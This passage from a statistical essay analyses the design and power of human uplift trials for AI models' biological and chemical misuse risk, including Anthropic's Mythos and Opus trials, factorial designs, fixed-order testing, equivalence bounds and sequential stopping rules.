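| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | – | 4.3 |

People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but they also had one day less. Among the first three models, the number of critical failures follows the number of days allowed, not the order in which Anthropic released the models. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results. Both of the most recent trials allowed 16 hours of work, so the extra day may have mattered little, but the averages are not enough to determine this.

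The April comparison had an internet-only group of six people, ten people with Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview. It also included five runs in which Mythos Preview worked as an agent without a human participant. For reference, Anthropic showed the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had ten people with the model and its own control group of eleven. Of the three models, only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were tested with the same deadline.

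The groups in the April comparison do not all seem to have worked at the same time. Anthropic had already reported the average of 6.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6 in early February, but it did not make an early version of Mythos Preview available internally until February 24. Unless Anthropic repeated the Opus 4.6 arm and got the same average, it reused the earlier results. It does not say whether the six control participants were new. Reusing an arm reduces the number of new participants needed but brings back the problems of comparing models across separate trials. Statistical methods for reusing old participants' data can reduce these problems but not remove them.

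Anthropic reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. They also averaged fewer critical failures than protocols written with Opus 4.6 (4.3 compared with 6.6), but Anthropic does not call this difference significant. Whether chance could explain it depends on how much individual results varied.

The reported results set limits on that variation. The best protocol with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. With an average of 4.3 among twelve people, the standard deviation must have been between about 0.9 and 2.5. For Opus 4.6, whose best protocol also had two failures, it must have been at least 1.6. If it was 2.5 in both groups, the standard error of the difference is

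2.5 × √(1/12 + 1/10) = 1.07 critical failures

The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 0.1 to 4.5. The minimum detectable effect is about 3.2, which is larger than the improvement Anthropic observed. Detecting an improvement of one critical failure would take about 100 people per arm.

Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 is harder because the deadlines differed by a day. One solution is to measure each model against its own control group, so that anything affecting both groups in a trial cancels out. But this adds the random error of two control groups, which had six and eleven people. The standard error becomes 55 percent larger than in a direct comparison of the two model groups, and the minimum detectable effect rises to nearly five critical failures. A direct comparison is more precise, but any difference may be due to the extra day rather than the model.

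The small control group was a smaller problem. Dividing the same 28 people equally among the three human arms would have reduced the variance of the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet by about 14 percent, but increased the variance of the comparison between the two models by about 17 percent. Assigning most participants to the model arms is sensible if the main question is whether the new model is better than the old one.

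### Fixed thresholds and runs without people

For the virology task, Anthropic used a threshold for the average number of critical failures, not for a ratio to the control group. Estimating one average takes a quarter as many people as estimating the difference between two equal arms with the same precision. With N people in a single arm, the average has a variance of σ²/N, while the difference between two arms of N/2 people has a variance of 4σ²/N. However, comparing the average with a fixed threshold shows how well people perform with the model, not how much the model improves their performance.

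Twelve participants were enough to show that Mythos Preview had not reached the current threshold, an average below 1.8 critical failures. Even with the largest possible standard deviation, 2.5, its average of 4.3 is about 3.5 standard errors above that threshold. But Anthropic had previously used a threshold of 4.5, which it replaced in the February card after further analysis and advice from experts. Mythos Preview's average was below the old threshold by less than one standard error. Anthropic changed the threshold before the Mythos Preview result, so the change was not a response to it. Still, the change affected the conclusion much more than a few more participants could have.

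The five agent runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for people using the same model. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives their average score as 0.68, against 0.27 for the internet-only group. Like a benchmark, these runs do not directly measure uplift. They are useful partly because adding them takes no participants away from the human arms. Anthropic could estimate the agent's average precisely with 100 runs, but the comparison with people would still be limited by the twelve participants in the human arm.

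### Trials of open-ended work

The February card also describes a trial in which Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists with doctorates between a model group and an internet-only group. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. The model group scored about twice as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between people using Opus 4.6 and people using Opus 4.5, and took this as one sign that the newer model did not provide a creative leap.

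When groups are small, a non-significant difference between two models is weak evidence that they provide similar uplift. With ten people in each group, a trial has less than a 20 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

Anthropic describes no control group for the scenario trial in the April card. Ten biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological event. Anthropic would have considered a single plan notable if graders judged that the model had substantially improved it and that it was credible to carry out, and if the results also stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard, and the graders judged the overall results to be similar to those of earlier models.

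Looking for one outstanding plan makes sense when a single success could be disastrous, since an average can hide it. But finding no such plan among ten participants is still compatible with a success rate of up to about one in four. If each participant had a 26 percent chance of writing one, the chance that none of the ten would do so is (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 5 percent.

### The move towards teams and expert judgment

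After April 2026, Anthropic ran human studies for some new models and skipped them for others. It used only automated tests for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, saying that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview in the relevant areas and that trials with people were therefore not worth their cost. Anthropic gave a similar reason in July for Claude Opus 5, which it judged to be behind Claude Mythos 5.

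This policy reserves participants for the models most likely to change a decision. However, it requires knowing which model is more capable, and automated tests do not always make that clear. Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on several of them, so Anthropic also cited a small experiment in which each model had to plan a protein-design project without help. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another. If the models were equally good, Mythos 5 would have had a one-in-three chance of producing the best of the three runs. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated the experiment at scale, but it also had other evidence, including observations of Opus 5 getting stuck checking its own work.

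Anthropic ran new human studies for Mythos 5, released in June, but did not list the virology protocol trial among them. It repeated the scenario trial with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. This gave five observations, compared with ten in April. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic describes the uplift over the internet-only group as significant but reports no scores or statistical test. A trial with groups this small can reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 standard deviations or more.

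The result that concerned Anthropic most came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of whom specialized in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a strategy with Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed every pair with one, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had made up for the missing expertise.

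With six pairs, this ranking is not strong evidence. If specialists and non-specialists were equally good, two non-specialist pairs would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Even the most extreme result, with all three non-specialist pairs ahead of all three specialist pairs, would happen by chance one time in 20. Every pair had the model, so the exercise could not measure the gap between the groups without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but their estimate cannot replace a control arm.

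Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026 with one fewer pair. This time the two specialist pairs scored slightly higher than the three non-specialist pairs, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Anthropic again concluded that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. Chance alone could easily reverse the order of the groups between two exercises of this size. Even if both specialist pairs had outscored all three non-specialist pairs, chance would produce that ranking one time in ten, so no ranking could have been significant at the 5 percent level.

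The assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied more on expert ratings. Experts worked with the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, the same level as Mythos 5, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts gave a median of 2, and those who had also evaluated Mythos 5 rated the new model as equal or worse. Having the same experts rate both models is efficient because each expert's strictness cancels out of the comparison. But the experts know which model they are using, and three chemistry ratings that disagree this much do not support a precise conclusion. A larger panel would help, as would giving outside assessors access to the underlying results.

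*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, describes the evaluations as having drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks", because models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. This is fair about the direction but somewhat harsh, since experts can notice a dangerous ability that no rubric anticipated, and Anthropic gives specific reasons for its judgments, such as poor strategic choices and errors that only a specialist would catch. However, expert ratings cannot provide an estimate of how much better people perform with the model than without it.

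### Trials by other developers

Published trials with a separate group for each model are uncommon outside Anthropic. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and listed only one human uplift trial, Anthropic's planning trial. The list omitted OpenAI's trial of 100 people from January 2024, and it does not cover trials published after the comparison.

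Readers cannot compare the uplift from two named developers' models under the same conditions using either the bundle arm in the eight-week laboratory trial or the two unnamed models in the RAND trial.

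## Which comparisons should get participants first

With 100 or 150 participants, researchers can usually answer only one question about uplift reliably, so they have to choose which comparisons to prioritize. The choice depends on which decision each comparison informs and how many participants it needs.

Suppose people score 30 points on average with the internet alone, 35 with an existing model, 40 with a new model and 42 with both models, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows how many people each comparison needs for 80 percent power with a two-sided test, if the trial includes only the groups being compared.

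| Comparison | Decision it informs | Difference in points | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models against the internet alone | Whether available AI adds to the danger at all | 12 | 88 |
| Both models against the existing model | Whether releasing the new model adds to what people can already do | 7 | 256 |
| New model against the existing model | Whether the old model's safeguards are enough for the new one | 5 | 502 |
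| New model against the internet alone | Whether the new model is dangerous by itself | 10 | 126 |
| Both models against the sum of their separate effects | Whether developers can safely assess the models one at a time | 3 (12 instead of 15) | 5,576 |

Comparing the full bundle with the internet needs the fewest participants because it measures the largest effect. It should come first when a government or research institute wants to know whether AI makes a dangerous task easier.

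The choice is harder for a developer deciding whether to release a model. If the existing model will stay available, the release adds 7 points, and a comparison with the internet alone overstates its effect. But a developer that compares each new model only with the last one can miss a gradual rise in scores, which one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. Five releases that each add 3 points would raise scores by 15 points. A trial would need about 1,400 people to detect a 3-point rise, but only 56 to detect the 15-point rise. An internet-only arm is therefore worth keeping even when the decision concerns only the newest model.

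### Why interactions need so many people

The last comparison in the table measures an interaction, the amount by which the effect of two tools together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers usually estimate it with a two-by-two factorial design, randomly assigning people to four equal groups that get neither tool, only tool A, only tool B, or both.

With N people in total, each group has N/4 people, and its average has a variance of 4σ²/N. The main effect of tool A is the difference between everyone who has it and everyone who does not, so it compares two halves of the trial:

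standard error of a main effect = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect of tool A among people who have tool B, minus its effect among people who do not. This calculation uses all four averages, and their variances add up to 16σ²/N:

standard error of the interaction = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many to detect one half that size. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs 196 people to detect a main effect of 8 points, 784 to detect an interaction of 8 points and 3,136 to detect an interaction of 4 points.

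In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman treats half the main effect as a reasonable default size for an interaction. This fits a treatment that works everywhere but somewhat better in some conditions, such as one with a gain of 25 points in one group and 15 in another. A study with 80 percent power for the main effect has only 10 percent power for an interaction of this size. When the interaction does reach significance, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. Gelman therefore advises researchers to accept uncertainty about interactions instead of looking for significant ones.

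Interactions are even harder to detect when some participants don't use the tools they are offered, as a commenter on Gelman's post points out. If 80 percent of the people offered each tool use it, and their choices are independent, only 64 percent of those offered both will use both. The measured interaction then shrinks to 64 percent of its full size, and the trial needs about 2.4 times as many people to detect it.

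Whether two tools interact also depends on the scale. Suppose that 10 percent of people succeed with neither tool, 20 percent with either one and 40 percent with both. Each tool doubles the success rate whether or not people have the other, so there is no interaction in relative terms. But in percentage points, the separate effects add up to 20 and the combined effect is 30, an interaction of 10 points. Researchers need to choose the scale before they see the data. Detecting the 10-point interaction would take about 2,000 people, compared with about 60 for the combined effect.

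### Harm that appears only when people combine tools

Two tools that are each useless alone might be dangerous together, for example if one produces a plan and the other corrects the errors that would have made it fail. A trial without an arm that gets both tools would miss this harm, however many participants it enrolled.

Suppose that neither tool has any effect alone but the two together raise scores by 11.2 points. A two-arm trial comparing the bundle with a control can detect this difference with 100 people. A two-by-two trial needs 200, because half of its participants are in the single-tool groups, and it needs 400 to show that the effect is an interaction. In a first trial, detecting a combined harm matters more than proving that the combination is responsible, and it takes a quarter as many participants.

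Medical researchers have faced the same choice. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* (Wolbers, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2011) describes plans for a trial of two changes to the treatment of tuberculous meningitis, a rare infection. Testing both changes together against standard treatment required 750 patients, which would have made it the largest trial of the disease. A factorial trial would have needed about 6,000 to detect the separate effect of each change, provided that the weaker one contributed at least 35 percent of the benefit. It would have needed about 12,000 to detect that the combination worked no better than either change alone.

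A factorial trial that is too small can also mislead. Wolbers and colleagues calculated that a trial with 1,500 patients and two equally effective drugs would have a 25 percent chance of showing a significant effect for both drugs and a 50 percent chance of showing it for only one. In the second case, the benefit would seem to come from one drug alone, although both contributed equally.

Wolbers and colleagues recommend testing the combination first when a large enough factorial trial is impractical, the two treatments rest on the same idea and probably either both work or both fail, and any interaction between them is moderate. They add that neither treatment should be much more costly or toxic than the other. A bundle of similar chatbots fits these conditions fairly well. A chatbot combined with specialized biology software fits them less well, since one might work without the other and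 the two could interact strongly. Wolbers and colleagues also note that drug regulators usually want evidence for each component. A developer deciding whether to release a single model has a similar problem, because testing the bundle doesn't show that model's separate effect.

Factorial designs are better when researchers expect few of the tools to work. If only one of two tools has an effect, a factorial trial has about as much power to detect it as a trial of the combination, and it also shows which tool works. According to *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently*, the design suits interventions that are unlikely to affect each other's benefit. Under *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a reporting standard, researchers should state whether their sample size assumed an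 interaction. Researchers running uplift trials should do the same, because an analysis that assumes no interaction can give a misleading average for each tool.

### Testing in a fixed order

Researchers who rank their comparisons before seeing the data can avoid dividing the significance level among them. In fixed-order testing, a form of gatekeeping, they test the most important comparison at the full 5 percent level. If it is significant, they test the next one at 5 percent too, and continue in order until a comparison is not significant.

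This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5 percent. The researchers can make a false positive only if they get a significant result on the earliest comparison that has no real effect. They test that comparison at the 5 percent level, so this happens at most 5 percent of the time.

*Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, a 2026 trial protocol, applies the method to an AI coach for athletes. The researchers first test its effect on anxious thoughts, then whether that effect lasts, then its effect on physical anxiety, and finally on self-confidence. If one test fails, they report the later results only as description.

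An uplift trial of 150 people could test the full bundle first. Fifty people have the internet alone, 50 have the existing models, and 50 have the full bundle, which is the existing models plus a new one. Their success rates are 18.8, 29.6 and 40.4 percent, as in the earlier example. The researchers first compare the full bundle with the internet. If the result is significant, they then compare the full bundle with the existing models. The table shows the chance of a significant result on each comparison with one-sided tests.

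| Comparison | Fixed order | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Full bundle against the internet | 79% | 68% |
| Full bundle against the bundle without the new model | 29% | 21% |

Fixed-order testing does better on both comparisons. Requiring the bundle to beat the internet first barely reduces the power of the test of the new model. That test would have only 31 percent power without the requirement, and when the full bundle clearly beats the smaller one, it nearly always beats the internet as well.

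The researchers could also move 20 people out of the smaller-bundle arm and divide them between the other two arms. This would raise the power of the main comparison to 85 percent but lower the chance of detecting the new model's contribution to 26 percent.

The method's main weakness is that its conclusions depend on the order of the comparisons. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes*, a 2026 review, objects that the same result can count as significant in one order and go untested in another, and that stopping early wastes data that people worked to collect. In the example, suppose the researchers also want to compare the smaller bundle with the internet. This comparison has about a 32 percent chance of success if they put it second, but about 4 percent if they put it third.

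The objection is fair, but it mostly concerns which results researchers may call significant. They can still publish an estimate and a confidence interval for every comparison. A fixed order works well for two or three questions with a clear ranking, and poorly for a list of equally important models.

### What a bundle-first trial can miss

A trial of a bundle can fail to show an effect even when one of the bundle's tools helps a lot. Suppose a bundle contains three models, only one of them helps, and a third of the participants rely on each. If the useful model raises success from 18.8 to 40.4 percent among the people who rely on it, the bundle raises overall success only to 26 percent. A trial with 75 people in each of two arms has about 28 percent power to detect that increase.

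A trial that gave each model its own arm would have a 49 percent chance of identifying the useful one, even after a Bonferroni correction. The bundle design does better only if slightly more than half of its participants get the useful model's full benefit. A null result from a bundle is therefore weak evidence about its best tool unless participants could find that tool and had reason to use it. Training people on each tool's strengths would help, but would also make the test less like unguided use.

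A positive result does not show which tool helped, so a developer that controls only one of the models would need another trial to find out.

Records of how people used the tools are a poor substitute for that trial. In the eight-week laboratory study, Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of the models were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95 percent confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). This result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit, or struggling participants asking for more help.

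### Missed risks and false alarms

A looser significance level is one way to act on OpenAI's argument that missing a real risk may do more harm than raising a false alarm.

The next table gives the power of each test on its own in the same 150-person trial with three equal arms. The last column compares the number of people needed for 80 percent power with the number needed when testing at the 5 percent level.

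| One-sided significance level | Power, full bundle against the internet | Power, full bundle against the bundle without the new model | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 31% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 44% | 73% |
| 20% | 94% | 62% | 46% |

Raising the significance level from 5 to 20 percent doubles the chance of detecting the new model's contribution, or cuts the required sample by more than half, but it also produces more false alarms. A developer that tested ten harmless models would expect an average of two false alarms at the 20 percent level and 0.5 at the 5 percent level.

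The best level depends on how costly each error is and how likely a real uplift was before the trial. Suppose there is one chance in five that the new model raises success by the assumed 10.8 points, and otherwise it has no effect. A missed uplift costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If α is the significance level and a false alarm costs one unit, then

expected cost = 0.8α + 0.2 × 10 × (1 − power)

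The expected loss is about 1.43 units at a significance level of 5 percent and 0.93 at 20 percent. It is lowest, about 0.64, near 60 percent. At that level the researchers would raise the alarm for most harmless models, which amounts to assuming that a model is dangerous unless the trial gives evidence that it is not. If missing a risk is this harmful and the trial is this small, it makes more sense to ask for evidence of safety directly.

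### Upper bounds as evidence of safety

A non-significant result is not evidence of safety, because smaller trials are more likely to miss a real effect. If AI raises success from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, a trial with 75 people per arm will miss the effect about 9 percent of the time, and one with ten per arm will miss it about 71 percent of the time. A developer that had to show only the absence of a significant uplift would therefore have an incentive to run as small a trial as possible.

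A one-sided equivalence test reverses this incentive because it requires the upper confidence bound to lie below a preset limit. A small trial has a wide confidence interval, so it will usually fail the test even if the model is harmless.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used such a rule for the heart risks of new diabetes drugs in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Before approval, a company had to show that the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show it was below 1.3. The FDA also told companies to consider the estimate itself, because an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8.

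The rule was demanding because the precision of a ratio depends on the number of events, such as heart attacks, in each group. If x₁ and x₂ are these numbers and events are rare, then

standard error of the logarithm of the ratio ≈ √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

If a drug has no effect on risk, a company needs about 90 events in total for an 80 percent chance of an upper limit below 1.8, and about 460 for an upper limit below 1.3. The FDA let companies combine their trials and asked them to include high-risk patients so that they would observe enough events.

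In an uplift trial, the events are successes, and the eight-week laboratory trial had only nine in its core sequence. If 6.6 percent of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 640 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8. Ruling out 2.8, the ratio Anthropic used for its planning trial, would take about 210 per arm. Claude Opus 4 would not have passed a test that required ruling out 2.8, because the interval around its ratio of 2.53 extended well above that.

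Hong and colleagues' combined analysis of the laboratory tasks gave a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded from the upper bound that the models probably did not raise success on a typical task more than 2.6-fold. This is more informative than the lack of significance, but weaker than passing a preset threshold, because they had not named an acceptable ratio in advance and chose the analysis after the trial.

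Outcomes measured as scores require fewer participants. With 75 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 3.3 points. If a tool has no effect, the trial has an 80 percent chance of producing a one-sided 95 percent upper bound below 8 points. If the tool adds 3 points, that figure rises to about 11. A trial of 150 people could therefore rule out a large uplift but not a small one.

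Requiring evidence of safety also changes when a trial should correct for multiple comparisons. If a developer will release a set of tools only when every one passes, it can test each at the 5 percent level without a correction. It would wrongly approve the set only if a dangerous tool passed by mistake, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. However, this rule makes a harmless set less likely to be approved. With four harmless tools that each have an 80 percent chance of passing, all four would pass about 41 percent of the time if the tests were independent, and somewhat more often with a shared control arm. If the developer can release each tool separately, it has several chances to approve a dangerous one, which is a reason to use a correction.

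The threshold is hard to choose. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance, and calls the guidance controversial. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing*, the draft replacement dropped the uniform risk limit and asked for a minimum amount of testing, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure. A minimum sample size is easier to check than an upper bound, but it does not guarantee a precise answer when events are rare.

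An upper bound also applies only to the people and the task in the trial. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse does not rule out uplift on others. The expert also noted that safety decisions often depend on how well people will use a model after several years of practice, which a trial with today's users does not measure.

### Screening tools before testing people

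Benchmarks and AI agents can test many tools without human participants, so researchers could use them to screen tools before a trial. Suppose again that one of three tools works, and that a 150-person trial of all three has a 49 percent chance of identifying it. If researchers instead use screening to pick one tool, and put 75 people in its arm and 75 in the control arm, the trial has 91 percent power when they have picked the tool that works. Screening therefore improves the chance of identifying that tool if it leads researchers to pick it more than about 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice.

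No trial has measured that percentage for uplift, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on biology benchmarks, including tests of laboratory protocols and virology, yet they found no significant uplift in the laboratory. They suggest that benchmark questions use expert language and that novices may not recognize a wrong answer. A high score therefore does not guarantee a large uplift, but the trial could not test whether benchmarks rank models correctly because all the models were in the same arm.

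Benchmarks seem to predict human results better when people do the same kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology benchmark questions with or without language models. Access raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and often brought it close to or above that of the models alone. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, where novices scored 0.53 with the models and 0.58 without them. A screen based on short questions would have missed this difference.

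Research on medical chatbots suggests the same. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that good benchmark performance is necessary but not sufficient for good performance with patients, whose questions are often unclear and spread over several messages. It adds that no benchmark can establish whether the outcome it measures is a good proxy for the real one.

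Researchers can also ask a model to simulate the participants. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's answers. The best model closed about 40 percent of the gap between a uniform guess and the real human responses, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. The choice of simulator therefore matters, though newer models may do better.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines whether simulations predict experimental effects by reanalyzing predictions from GPT-4, a 2023 model, for 156 comparisons in survey experiments. The predicted and observed effects correlated at 0.81, so the predictions ranked interventions fairly well.

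The predictions were less accurate about the size of the effects. GPT-4 passed a test of agreement to within 0.2 standard deviations on 58 comparisons, but always predicting no effect would also have passed on 42 of them. The other 16 showed real predictive ability, since random predictions would have passed where predicting no effect failed fewer than two times on average. Compared with always predicting no effect, GPT-4's predictions reduced the squared error by 10 percent before rescaling and 66 percent afterwards. In a newer test, information about other people's views changed participants' beliefs by 0.35 standard deviations, but changed the beliefs of simulated participants based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only 0.07.

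These results are moderately encouraging, because choosing arms depends more on ranking the effects correctly than on estimating their exact sizes. But the results concern attitudes and beliefs, and a model that can predict survey answers may not predict where a novice will get stuck in a laboratory.

Checking a screen against human results also takes many participants. Shao and colleagues calculate that a human trial needs at least 136 people per arm before any independent simulation can pass a test of agreement to within 0.2 standard deviations, and about 540 for 0.1. Most uplift trials are smaller than this, so researchers would probably have to check a screen against many trials together.

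AI agents may be more useful for improving a trial's design. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using them as extra pilot participants, to find unclear instructions or unintended shortcuts before people take part. Agents could also attempt a task thousands of times with each combination of tools, enough to detect even a small interaction between tools. Finding one would be a reason to include that combination in the human trial, but it would not show that people benefit in the same way, since they may ignore a tool or be confused by having several.

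The greatest danger of screening is that it removes a harmful tool before anyone has tested it with people. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving low-scoring tools in the bundle arm and using the screen only to decide which tools get their own arm. People in the bundle arm can still discover a use for a tool whose score understated its usefulness.

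## Designs that stop early, drop arms or add new ones

Researchers can use early participants' results to decide which tools to assign to later participants. If they plan interim analyses, which examine the results before the trial ends, they can stop the trial once the answer is clear, drop the arms that do worst, or add an arm for a newly released model. These designs can reduce the number of participants needed or give the remaining comparisons more power. They help only if outcomes arrive while people are still joining, and the statistical tests must account for the repeated analyses.

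### Why repeated looks cause false positives

Suppose a model has no effect, and researchers test for a difference after every 30 participants and stop at the first significant result. The estimate fluctuates by chance as people join, so each additional test makes a false positive more likely. For two-sided tests at the 5 percent level, the overall false positive rate is 8.3 percent with two equally spaced tests, 14.2 percent with five and 24.6 percent with twenty, according to Zhang's course slides, *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*.

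Two independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 9.75 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Two looks at one trial have a lower chance because the second look includes the people from the first, which makes the two test statistics correlated. If n₁ people have finished at the first look and n₂ at the second, the correlation is √(n₁/n₂), or 0.71 when n₁ is half of n₂.

A group sequential design keeps the overall rate at 5 percent by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, a difference has to reach 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it. As *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) explains, the threshold at look j of K is

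threshold = c√(K/j)

where c is the threshold at the last look. With five looks, c is 2.04 and the thresholds are 4.56, 3.22, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors.

Both methods slightly raise the maximum sample size but lower the average if the model works. The table applies Zhang's factors for 90 percent power to a trial that would need 150 people with a single analysis. The averages assume the true effect is as large as the researchers expected.

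| Design | Maximum sample factor | Average sample factor | Maximum people | Average people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 150 | 150 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, two looks | 1.01 | 0.85 | 152 | 128 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | 1.03 | 0.75 | 155 | 113 |
| Pocock, five looks | 1.21 | 0.68 | 182 | 102 |

If the model has no effect, the trial stops early at most 5 percent of the time, so it almost always uses the maximum sample size. Pocock's method would then need about 30 more people than a trial with one analysis. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025), written with animal experiments in mind, still rates Pocock higher on a measure that weighs the evidence against the sample size. According to Zhang, most clinical trials use more conservative boundaries like O'Brien-Fleming, partly because early data are less reliable. O'Brien-Fleming also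 seems better for uplift trials, since several of the largest have found no significant effect.

### When to look

The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming methods assume equally spaced looks. Alpha spending removes this requirement. Before the trial, researchers choose a function that says how much of the 5 percent they may have used by the time any given fraction of the data is in. One such function, which *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) uses, is

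error spent by fraction t = αt^ρ

With a one-sided α of 5 percent and ρ equal to 3, a look at the halfway point may spend 0.05 × 0.5³, or 0.6 percent, which gives a threshold of 2.50 standard errors. If delays postpone the look until 60 percent of the data are in, it may spend 1.1 percent and the threshold falls to 2.30. The researchers can move a look for practical reasons, but not because the results seem promising.

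The timing of interim looks affects how much a design reduces the average sample size. He, Cro and Billot (2025), in *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials*, redesigned a trial of hydrocortisone that aimed to detect a fall in septic shock from 40 to 25 percent. The original O'Brien-Fleming design had looks at one third and two thirds of the data, and the first look had a 1.9 percent chance of stopping the trial if the drug worked as hoped. Moving the looks to 57 and 76 percent of the data raised that chance to 27.6 percent. The average sample fell from 263 to 253, while the maximum rose from 308 to 310. According to earlier work they cite, the best time for a single interim look is at about half of the data for a Pocock-type boundary and two thirds for an O'Brien-Fleming type.

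Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, so a developer that does it has good evidence that uplift exists but a poor estimate of its size. Weigl and Ponocny (2020), in *Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research*, demonstrate a two-stage design on existing survey data. A single analysis would have needed 170 people. The two-stage design needed at most 176, and the result crossed the stopping boundary at the first look, after 88. But with 44 people in each group, only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more could have crossed that boundary. Every study that stops at that look will therefore report at least a medium-sized effect, even if the true effect is small.

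### Stopping because a model seems to have no effect

A trial can also stop for futility, when it has little chance of finding an effect if it continues. Stopping for futility would reduce the number of participants needed in a trial of a harmless model. A company that stops a drug trial for futility usually abandons the drug, but an AI developer might release the model after stopping an uplift trial, so the evidence at that point has to support a claim of safety.

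Suppose a trial with 75 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points finds no difference at the halfway point. If it stops there, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the uplift is about 7.6 points. If it continues and still finds no difference, the bound falls to 5.4 points. A rule that stops the trial because significance has become unlikely does not account for this loss of precision.

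It would be better to stop only when the data rule out the smallest uplift that matters. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) describes such a rule, using intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the data.

### Looking at any time

With a confidence sequence, researchers calculate a new interval after each result, and the method guarantees a 95 percent probability that all the intervals contain the true effect. They can therefore check the results whenever they like and stop for any reason without invalidating the intervals.

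The drawback of confidence sequences is that they give wider intervals. An ordinary 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. For normally distributed scores, a common type of confidence sequence, built by averaging over possible effect sizes, extends at least 3.03. That makes it about 55 percent wider even at the sample size for which the researchers tuned it, so a trial would need about 2.4 times as many people to get an interval as narrow as the ordinary one.

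Sokolova and Sokolov explain the matching significance test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one dollar. Before each pair of participants finishes, the bettor stakes a fraction of the money on the person with the AI succeeding and the person without it failing. The bet loses if the reverse happens, and the money stays the same if both succeed or both fail. If the AI has no effect, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore significant at the one-sided 5 percent level, no matter how many times the researchers have checked the results.

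With the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned their trial, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, the best fraction to bet is

(0.404 × 0.812 − 0.596 × 0.188)/(0.404 × 0.812 + 0.596 × 0.188) = 0.49

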